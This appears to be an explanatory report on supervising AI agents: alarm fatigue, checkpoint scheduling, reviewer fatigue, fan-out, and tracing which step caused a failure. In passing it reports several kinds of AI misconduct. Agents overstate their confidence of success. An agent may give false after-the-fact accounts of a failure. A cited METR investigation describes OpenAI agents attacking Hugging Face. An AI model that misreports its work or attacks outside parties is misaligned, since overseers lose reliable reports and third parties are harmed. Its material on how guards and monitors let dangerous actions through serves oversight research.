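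A bigger problem is that the percentage of correct answers means little when faults are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, an alarm that never goes off is right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues encountered this problem when they assessed a program that warns controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its accuracy was well above the crossover when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, but below even the 39% at the bottom of the interval when they excluded those pairs. When a company reports that its agent's safety check is "95% accurate", readers therefore learn very little about whether the check will help.

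### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

Psychologists call it the "cry wolf" effect when false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed.

In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a 2025 interview study, intensive care nurses described silencing alarms that kept sounding for the same patient. One said that a patient's blood pressure fell while a colleague had her back turned, and nobody noticed in time because someone had silenced the alarm. Accounts like this show that the danger is real, but not how often it happens or how many alarms nurses were right to silence.

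About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Between 1986 and 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false warnings, after adjustment for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. However, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found that a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people took protective action. People's beliefs about that share also did not match the actual figures. These findings weaken the simplest explanation of the deaths, that residents keep count of false warnings and stop responding. But people may misremember their own behaviour, and deaths measure harm more directly.

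The strongest evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from professionals. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 conflict alerts, of which 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

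The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and were already managing them, so the alert was a second check. A nurse with her back to the patient depends on the alarm. Someone supervising an AI agent is usually closer to the nurse's position, because she is doing other work and may know little about what the agent has done. False alarms are therefore likely to do more harm in supervising an agent than in the control room.

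### Trusting a system the right amount

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is the standard account of how much people should trust a machine. They define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as approving an agent's work without checking it, and too little leads to disuse, such as turning off a helpful alarm.

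Lee and See add that trust should also distinguish between levels of ability and between parts of a system. A developer may know that an agent gets 95% of its tasks right, and trust it accordingly, but still misjudge when to step in if the agent is nearly perfect at writing tests and unreliable at changing databases. To apply the intervention rule, she needs a value of p for the particular action, which she can't get from an overall impression of the agent.

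People learn from experience, but slowly. Schuler describes experiments in which Hutchinson and colleagues had people identify underwater vessels with an aid whose accuracy switched between 55% and 95%. Participants increased their use of the aid slowly when it improved and reduced it more sharply when it got worse. In a later experiment, they used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust. These participants got far more practice with failures than most supervisors will. A developer who sees one serious failure a year has almost nothing to learn from, and by then the company may have replaced the model behind the agent.

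### Can the agent say when it needs help?

The agent could supply p itself by stating its confidence in each action, and the system would escalate to the supervisor when that confidence fell too low. This would work only if the agent's stated confidence matched how often it was right, or was at least reliably lower for the actions that went wrong.

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Long Phan and colleagues asked leading models to answer difficult academic questions and state their confidence. The models were usually wrong but often highly confident, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers selected questions that earlier models got wrong. The models tested are also old by now.

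In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Jean Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. If such an agent had to ask for help whenever it thought failure was more likely than success, it would seldom ask, despite usually failing. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave better-calibrated estimates than asking whether it had succeeded.

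An agent's confidence estimates can be useful even if it is overconfident. If it is less confident about the tasks it fails, a designer can compare its stated confidence with the results in past traces and correct the numbers. Suppose that harm followed 1 in 200 actions when the agent reported less than 90% confidence, and 1 in 5,000 when it reported more. With a $2 check, a $5,000 loss and a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions, the system should escalate the first group and let the second proceed. This works even if the agent's stated confidence is far from its actual success rate. Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks suggests that agents can tell, to some extent, when they are likely to struggle. But Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates after finishing a task tended to separate successes from failures no better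 than their estimates beforehand, and possibly worse, which may be because agents are persuaded by their own reasoning as they work.

The correction also requires a lot of data when harm is rare. To be 95% sure that the chance of harm is below 0.0008, a designer would need to see about 3,750 similar actions in a row without any harm. If the loss were $1 million, the threshold would fall to 1 in 250,000, and the designer would need about 750,000 harmless actions. Few companies will have that many comparable cases before they next change the model or the agent's instructions.

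Even a well-calibrated agent can be 99% sure that a command will delete a database, and be right, without having considered whether anyone wants the database deleted. Its stated confidence is therefore most useful for deciding when to escalate minor, common mistakes, for which there are many past results. A designer should require approval for actions that could do severe or permanent damage, or forbid them, regardless of the agent's stated confidence.

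## How often to ask a person to check

The rule in the last section covers one decision at a time. In a workflow of a hundred steps, a mistake at step 3 can spoil the next 97 before anyone looks. Checking after every step would catch it at once, but would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will therefore complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

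| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can take on a task ten times as long with roughly the same chance of success. For example, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step is about as likely to finish 100 steps without a mistake as an agent that is 90% reliable is to finish 10. Zhou and colleagues note that the chance of finishing 10 steps at 90% reliability, about 35%, is close to the roughly 30% that agents scored on several benchmarks of multi-step tasks, although the models in those tests are now old.

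The formula is too pessimistic if the agent corrects some of its own mistakes, if some mistakes don't affect the result, or if errors come in clusters. When one misunderstanding causes ten bad steps in the same run, other runs have fewer errors than the average.

### Confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo

To find out how people deal with these errors, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Most of the participants followed the same cycle:

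1. **Confirmation.** The user compares the current state of the work with what she wanted.
2. **Diagnosis.** If something is wrong, she goes through the steps in order until she finds the first error.
3. **Correction.** She tells the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the faulty step and all the steps after it.

When a checkpoint comes late, problems take longer to diagnose and fix because there are more steps to search and more work to redo. An early checkpoint requires an extra confirmation. The researchers use their model to choose the set of checkpoints that minimises the total expected time.

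Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly from there is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + K + R + V(m − 1)]

The terms have the following meanings:

- C is the time it takes to confirm the state after step j.
- P(no error) is the chance that steps i + 1 to j all succeed, which is the product of their reliabilities.
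- V(j) is the expected time to finish from step j if all later checkpoints are in the best places. After the last step, it is zero.
- The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could be. Its probability is the chance that the steps before m succeed, multiplied by the chance that m fails.
- D is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, K the time to explain the correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
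- V(m − 1) appears because only the steps before the error now count as confirmed. The agent may also make a mistake in the steps it redoes, so the user has to check them again.

The agent's first attempt at the task is missing from the formula because it takes the same time whatever the schedule.

A task with 100 steps has 99 places for an optional checkpoint, which allows more than 10²⁹ possible schedules. Dynamic programming avoids comparing them all by solving the smallest problem first and reusing the answer. There is always a check after the last step, so from step 99 there is only one choice. From step 98, the next check can come after one step or two, and the calculation for step 99 provides most of what is needed to compare them. Working backwards to the start requires only 5,050 calculations.

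### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, each 90% reliable, and that confirming a state, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. We can leave out the time spent explaining corrections, since the user has to explain each one no matter when she finds the error.

First, let x be the expected time to finish when step 1 is already confirmed. The user confirms step 2, and there is a 10% chance that she has to inspect it, wait for the agent to redo it and start checking again:

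x = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + x), so x ≈ 1.33

Now let y be the expected time with a single check at the end:

y = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + y) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so y ≈ 1.88

The second term covers an error in step 1. The user inspects one step, the agent redoes both, and she starts over. The third term covers a correct step 1 followed by an error in step 2. She inspects both steps, and the agent redoes one. Checking after each step requires doing the x calculation twice, for a total of about 2.67.

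| Reliability per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

When each step is 90% reliable, most runs need no repair, so the extra check usually wastes time. At 50%, the check saves more time than it takes because it stops the agent from building on a bad first step. The two schedules take the same amount of time when each step is about 62% reliable. These figures assume that the user keeps to the same schedule after an error. If she could switch, the slower schedule would take slightly less time but would still be the slower one.

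### Longer tasks

In longer tasks, the best schedule usually lies between these extremes. For a simulated image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues assumed that confirming a state took 10 seconds, inspecting one step took 3, and redoing one took 10. With those times, a task of 100 steps at 99% reliability would have these expected costs, in addition to the agent's first attempt and any time spent explaining corrections:

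| Schedule | Expected time for checking and repair |
|---|---|
| One check at the end | About 11 minutes |
| A check after every step | About 17 minutes |
| A check after every 10 steps | About 3 minutes |

When errors are rare, a simple approximation gives nearly the same answer as the full calculation. If q is the chance of an error in one step, C the time to confirm, d the time to inspect a step and r the time to redo one, then:

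best number of steps between checks ≈ √(2C / (q × (d + r)))

In this case, the formula gives a check about every 12 steps. Because the frequency of checks varies with the square root of the mistake rate, an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes still needs half as many checks.

In a 16-step version of the simulation, the model placed a check after almost every step when reliability was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell quickly once reliability passed 80%, and at 99% the only check was at the end. When a group of steps was especially likely to fail, the model placed checks closer together around it.

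### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. The agent had only about a one-in-three chance of completing each task without an error, given the reliabilities used to set the checkpoints. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

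The model's checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Among participants, 81% preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that they disrupted the task.

Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every paired trial contained an error, whereas at the assumed reliabilities about a third of real runs would contain none, and extra checks would only slow those down. On the other hand, a first error is more likely to come early than late, which favours intermediate checks. The 13.54% saving therefore applies to this particular mix of errors and is not a reliable estimate of what a user would save at work.

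The comparison also gives little evidence about where the checks should go, because the only alternative was a check at the end. In a separate simulation, the model's schedule was only slightly better than randomly placed checks at the best frequency. When steps are about equally reliable, getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than placing them precisely.

A bigger limitation is that the model counts the agent's time redoing work as time lost to the user. In the test, 78% of the total time was spent waiting for the agent to carry out steps. Someone who answers email while the agent works loses much less time from a redo, and may lose more from each interruption. In the two-step example, if redoing a step takes none of the user's time, a single check at the end takes up less of it at every level of reliability. The redone steps still cost money to run, but a user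 who can do other work in the meantime should probably have fewer checkpoints than the test suggests.

### Where the model doesn't apply

In the model, the agent can redo any step and checkpoints come after actions, so it doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, which still need an approval prompt beforehand. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, even when the agent is expected to be accurate.

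The model also assumes that the user can tell whether a step is right or wrong. In the study of eight people, an agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. Whether this was an error depended on what the user cared about, and she might not have decided that until she saw the choice. A checkpoint can still be useful here because it lets her state a preference, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

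The assumption that reviewers are perfect is the hardest to accept. Once a user confirms a state, the model treats every earlier step as correct. But participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the error began, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself. If a user approves a state that contains a hidden error, she will start her next diagnosis too late in the trace to find it.

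More checks would help if each one gave the reviewer a fresh chance to notice the error. They would help much less if the error looked plausible every time, or if frequent checks made the reviewer less careful.

### When the reviewer tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores what happens if each request for review makes the next one less reliable. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing approval or too dangerous to run. It works as follows:

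1. A guard, made up of fixed rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically. The guard escalates the rest to a reviewer.
3. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, her reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, her reliability is:

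r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 50, she catches 80% of dangerous actions by her 60th review and only 20% from her 90th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it, or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. In the simulation, the safest rate of escalation was well below 100%:

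| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assigned a penalty of 50 to allowing an action that should have been blocked and 1 to a needless escalation. With those penalties and a perfect reviewer who didn't tire, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate nearly everything, which is almost the opposite of the advice when fatigue is included.

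However, a middle rate is safest only if the guard can tell, at least roughly, which actions are safe to leave out. Fatigue alone isn't enough, because in this formula even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of dangerous actions, so adding a review at the end of the queue never does harm. Extra reviews do harm when harmless actions earlier in the queue use up attention that later, dangerous ones need. If the guard chose actions at random and the reviewer's capacity was 50, reviewing 90 of the 125 actions would catch about 59% of the dangerous ones, while reviewing all of them would catch about 64%. A company whose guard can't tell which actions are safe therefore shouldn't use Turan's result to justify sending people fewer requests.

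This is a simulation by one author, and no data on real reviewers directly supports its assumed fatigue curve. Turan acknowledges this and claims only that the shape of the result holds, not the percentages. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that fresh reviewers are far from perfect too. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, whereas a real reviewer might see one dangerous action among hundreds.

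It is also uncertain which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer: cautious, pragmatic and strict about rules. The three reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

The reviewer in the simulation also never rests or shares the work. If three reviewers, each with a capacity of 50, split the 125 actions evenly, none would review more than 42, and under the simulation's rules they would catch every dangerous action. Real reviewers would miss some, but adding reviewers or regular breaks is worth considering before letting more actions run unchecked.

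### Deferring to people with limited capacity

The idea of a reviewer who tires comes from research on learning to defer, in which a program learns both how to classify cases and which ones to pass to a human expert. In the basic form of this method, the program should defer a case when the expert is more likely than the program to be right. Early versions treated the expert's reliability as fixed, but real experts' reliability varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

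Mou and colleagues therefore let the expert's estimated reliability change over time. Suppose a program is 80% likely to be right about a case. If the expert is right about 85% of such cases when fresh and 75% when tired, the program should pass the case to her only when she is fresh.

Their program uses an expert's recent results to estimate how reliable she is now. In tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed the changing accuracy of real image annotators, this worked better than ignoring changes over time. But the program gets evidence of her accuracy only from the cases it defers to her, and only if someone later verifies her decisions. That may never happen when she approves an AI agent's actions. The program may also stop deferring to a tired expert and so get no evidence that she has recovered.

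In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model an expert's fatigue by the number of cases she has already handled. In their simulation, experts improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse with each further case. Deferring a case to the expert now makes her less reliable later, so the program has to decide whether to give her this case or save her attention for a harder one. It learns to do this by trial and error, within limits on how many cases it may defer.

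Across four sets of images, the new method was about 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over different divisions of work between program and expert. This modest gain came from tests with simulated people who didn't recover during a session and found every case equally tiring. The new method still did best in a test where the simulated expert followed a curve from real mammogram readers, who correctly recalled 78% of cases at first and 66% after 100 readings.

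An employer can also set a fixed limit on each person's workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) tested this with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. Its method estimated each analyst's chance of making a mistake on each case, then assigned the cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit. On average, errors cost 8.4% less than with the comparison methods.

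A check that is worth making on its own may not be worth making when the reviewer's workload is limited. Suppose each check costs $2 of a reviewer's time, and checking a certain action would prevent an expected loss of $10. If she can do only 50 checks a day, and 50 other checks would each prevent an expected loss of at least $30, she should skip this one, because making it would mean skipping one of those.

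Too many escalations also create a queue. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study online platforms where a program sends some posts to human reviewers. When the reviewers fall behind, their decisions arrive late, and so does the feedback that would help the program improve. An AI agent that stops at an approval prompt has a similar problem, since a long queue delays harmless work as well as dangerous work.

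The image classifiers in these studies usually can't leave a case undecided, so they decide it themselves when the expert is tired. An agent, by contrast, can often wait until the next morning to delete a database. When an action is dangerous but not urgent, a reviewer's tiredness is a reason to delay it rather than let it run unchecked.

### One person supervising several machines

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once "fan-out." In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to deal with it. They treat interaction time more broadly as effort.

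fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an AI agent works well for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of its supervisor's time, the formula gives a fan-out of 5. The supervisor can attend to four other agents while the first one works.

This is usually too optimistic, because dealing with one machine takes longer when there are others. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: working out which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two hardly matter with a single robot. If the supervisor of the five agents needs three extra minutes to remember what each one was doing, her interaction time rises to 8 minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.5.

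Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried leaving a simulated robot alone and timing how long it made progress. The times were too long, because users often stepped in sooner, when they saw the robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In the study, the two most common models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

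Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise vary a great deal between tasks. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task gained little from having more than about eight robots. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) put the fan-out at 2.30 for a robot that could plan, which means that one robot took up about 43% of the operator's time. For a robot that couldn't plan, the fan-out was 1.66, or about 60% of the operator's time.

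The basic formula also assumes that machines need attention one at a time, and that the operator notices as soon as they do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, corrected it for delays in controlling drones. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, summarise three kinds of delay:

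- interaction delay, while the operator understands and solves the problem
- queueing delay, while she deals with other drones
- situation-awareness delay, before she responds to a new situation

Including these delays reduced the predicted number of drones an operator could control by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Cummings and Mitchell found that capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system that involved the operator only in exceptional cases. Automation can shorten the queue for the operator's attention, but it doesn't ensure that she understands the situation when she has to intervene.

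Queues also make it unwise to keep a supervisor busy all the time. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If the supervisor is busy for a fraction ρ of the day, the average wait is ρ / (1 − ρ) times the average time per request. If requests take 5 minutes on average, the average wait is 5 minutes when she is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 80%, and 45 minutes at 90%. The model overstates the wait when there are only a few agents, since an agent that is waiting doesn't make new requests, but waits still grow as she gets busier. In a simulation, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

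An average can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) recorded how much help a robot needed while collecting data on four manipulation tasks. In one task, a person intervened for 42 seconds of a 1,365-second run. At these rates, ten robots would take up a seemingly manageable 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. However, nobody ran ten robots together, and the paper warns that an average sets no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If alerts came at random in the most demanding task, more than a quarter would arrive while the operator was helping another robot. The paper proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that is waiting for help.

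AI agents are harder to supervise in parallel than the simple robots in Olsen and Wood's work, which stopped when they reached an obstacle. An agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on, so its neglect time can end without anyone noticing. A longer run also leaves more work to review. If a supervisor needs 5 minutes to check 20 minutes of an agent's work and 15 minutes to check an hour of it, the fan-out is 5 in both cases. A company that wants each developer to supervise more agents may therefore gain more by making the agents' work quicker to check than by letting them run longer.

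## Reconstructing which step went wrong

A supervisor will miss some failures however well she times her checks. Someone then has to work out which step went wrong, to repair the workflow and to decide who should answer for the harm.

### What the record has to contain

The hospital agent merged the files of two women with the same name after a clerk approved the merge. A log of the agent's messages alone would show a proposal, an approval and a merge. It wouldn't show whether the agent misread the women's birth dates or a faulty search tool gave it the wrong file. These failures need different repairs, and the investigator can't tell them apart without a fuller record.

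| Missing item | What the investigator can't establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs to each step | Whether the agent misread the files or received the wrong ones |
| Exact tool call, with its arguments | Whether the agent merged the same two files that the clerk approved |
| Result of the tool call | Whether the database returned a warning that the agent ignored |
| Permissions in force | Whether the agent could have merged the files without approval |
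| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Whether a later test uses the same system that failed |
| The prompt as the clerk saw it, and the times it appeared and she answered | Whether she could have noticed the mistake |

An investigator can easily miss what the clerk saw, because a log of the agent's commands doesn't include her screen. If the prompt appeared at 02:14:05 and she approved it at 02:14:07, she can't have opened both files. But that doesn't prove she was careless, since forty other prompts may have been waiting. The investigator needs the times of those prompts as well.

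*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and other code around the model, because any of them may have contributed to the failure. Such logs can contain personal information, so the paper suggests that incident reports could include redacted versions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that when one agent continues another's work, investigators may also have to combine the two agents' logs.

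In an experiment reported in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fuller records helped an AI agent find the step that went wrong. The researchers collected complete traces of 220 failures from three agent systems and had the agent look for the cause of each. It found the right step in 30% of cases with the complete trace, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the system description. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent or component fell less, from 66% to 54%. Even these unusually full traces do not record what a supervisor saw or when she answered, so they could not settle a question about the clerk.

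### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An investigator can also ask the agent what went wrong, and it will usually give a fluent answer. But a language model generates that answer afterwards from whatever material it can still read. If the relevant steps are no longer there, the answer may be plausible but wrong. The question can also shape the answer. An agent asked why it ignored a warning may apologise even if there was no warning.

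Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that an agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the mental states that the same behaviour would suggest in a person. An apology, for instance, doesn't show that the agent understood a rule when it broke it. They make a conceptual argument and take no position on whether agents have an inner life. They also cite evidence that people often misjudge the causes of their own actions, so an investigator should be cautious about the clerk's explanation too.

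METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an example from an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A reset had erased part of one agent's activity, and the agent later found messages it had written but did not remember sending, so any denial from it would have been worthless as evidence.

Reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, because it isn't an attempt to explain a known failure. It may still leave out what mattered. The later explanation is best treated as a lead. For example, if the agent blames a search tool for returning the wrong file, the investigator can check the logged result.

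### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. Most later work has adopted this definition.

In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive error is at the smallest t for which:

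Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The step that went wrong can come well before anyone sees a problem. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another made the decisive error when it left *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, out of one list and included the film below it. At step 19, the team answered five, when the correct answer was six.

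The definition depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are also corrected. Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in any run decisive, however trivial, because everything after it would go right. Deng and colleagues more sensibly ask what would happen if the workflow continued from the corrected step.

On that reading, some failures have no decisive error. Suppose an agent uses the wrong exchange rate at step 4 and, independently, leaves out an invoice at step 9. Correcting only one mistake still leaves the total wrong, so the investigator needs another way to measure how much each contributed.

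Chen and colleagues use a different rule when a later component is meant to check earlier work. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent misses it two steps later, the decisive error under their rule is the missed check, because the workflow could still have recovered until then.

The choice between these rules has serious consequences if investigators apply them to people. The hospital's decisive error is the agent's proposal to merge the files under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but it would be the clerk's approval under Chen and colleagues' rule. Their rule would also make human approval the decisive error in almost every failure the approver didn't catch. It is a poor guide to blame because Chen and colleagues wrote it to help developers debug software, and it takes no account of whether the checker had the time or information to do the job.

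### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, to test whether a language model could find decisive errors. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One. The tasks were realistic questions that required web searches, files and other tools.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, because they often had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had overlooked information or whether the information was never there.

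Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half.

Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to identify the agent at fault, with an accuracy of 53.5%. The step that went wrong was harder to find. Reading step by step worked best for this but was right only 14.2% of the time, while random guessing would have scored about 11.6% on the same average. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

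The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could use that to decide what to improve, but it wouldn't justify blaming that agent for a particular failure.

### How the leading methods work

Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a method from September 2025 that identified the right step 36.2% of the time. The best results among the methods considered here come from DeFA, which Deng and colleagues published in October 2026. It works in five stages:

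1. A language model links each step to the earlier steps it used. For example, it links a calculation to the search that supplied the number.
2. If the trace is long, the method divides it into segments. The model reads each one in full, along with summaries of the others.
3. The model marks steps that may have violated the requirements of the task.
4. It traces where each suspect step got its information and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the problem.
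5. It compares the suspects and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have led to success.

Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on Who&When and on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2, alongside those for the same model reading the whole log at once:

| Benchmark and method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
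|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, all at once | 67.4% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

DeFA finds the exact step that went wrong in Who&When logs much more often than reading the whole log at once does, but this advantage nearly disappears when any answer within three steps counts as correct. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the log at once did slightly better on this looser measure. A person who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain little from DeFA. However, many of these logs have ten steps or fewer, so an answer within three steps doesn't narrow the search much.

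The choice of benchmark makes an even bigger difference than the choice of method. The same simple method found the exact step four times as often in Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), that benchmark was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases in which the error caused a failure. This makes the correct answer far more certain than a label chosen afterwards. But an inserted error in an otherwise successful run is probably easier to spot than a poor decision among several others. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution for the benchmark's single-agent runs as "nearly saturated", but this may not apply to real failures.

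These methods all work after the failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions newer attempts to detect decisive errors while the agents are still working. If these attempts succeed, a supervisor could intervene at the decisive step instead of learning about it after the failure.

### Replaying the work with one step changed

The correction in DeFA's final stage is only hypothetical. In a replay, by contrast, the investigator restores the workflow to the point just before a suspect step, changes that step and lets the agents continue.

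One successful replay proves little, because agents don't behave the same way every time. If an agent fails a task only once in 50 attempts, a second attempt will probably succeed whatever the investigator changes. She therefore needs to compare repeated runs. Suppose she restarts the film task 20 times with the original mistake at step 16 and 20 times with it corrected. If the team succeeds once with the mistake and 17 times without it, she has good evidence that step 16 mattered.

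*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a variation in which the investigator has the same model repeat the suspect step, instead of supplying a correct action, and measures how the outcomes change. Repeating step 3, for example, also gives every later step another chance to go right, so step 3 can appear responsible for a mistake at step 16. The method includes a rule to allow for this. Its tests used artificial cases with known causes, so they don't show how well it would explain real failures.

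In Chen and colleagues' study, adding replay raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures, which is a small gain for the extra work. Replay is also impossible unless someone has preserved the system and its surroundings. A website may have changed since the failure, and the investigator can't resend a real payment to see what happens. She needs a safe copy of the tools and the same version of the model.

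### Where the labellers disagree

A method's accuracy measures only how often it agrees with the benchmark's labels, and experts don't always agree on those. Zhang and colleagues' labellers were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and discussed those cases until they reached a consensus. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between labellers before any discussion. It was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step went wrong, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

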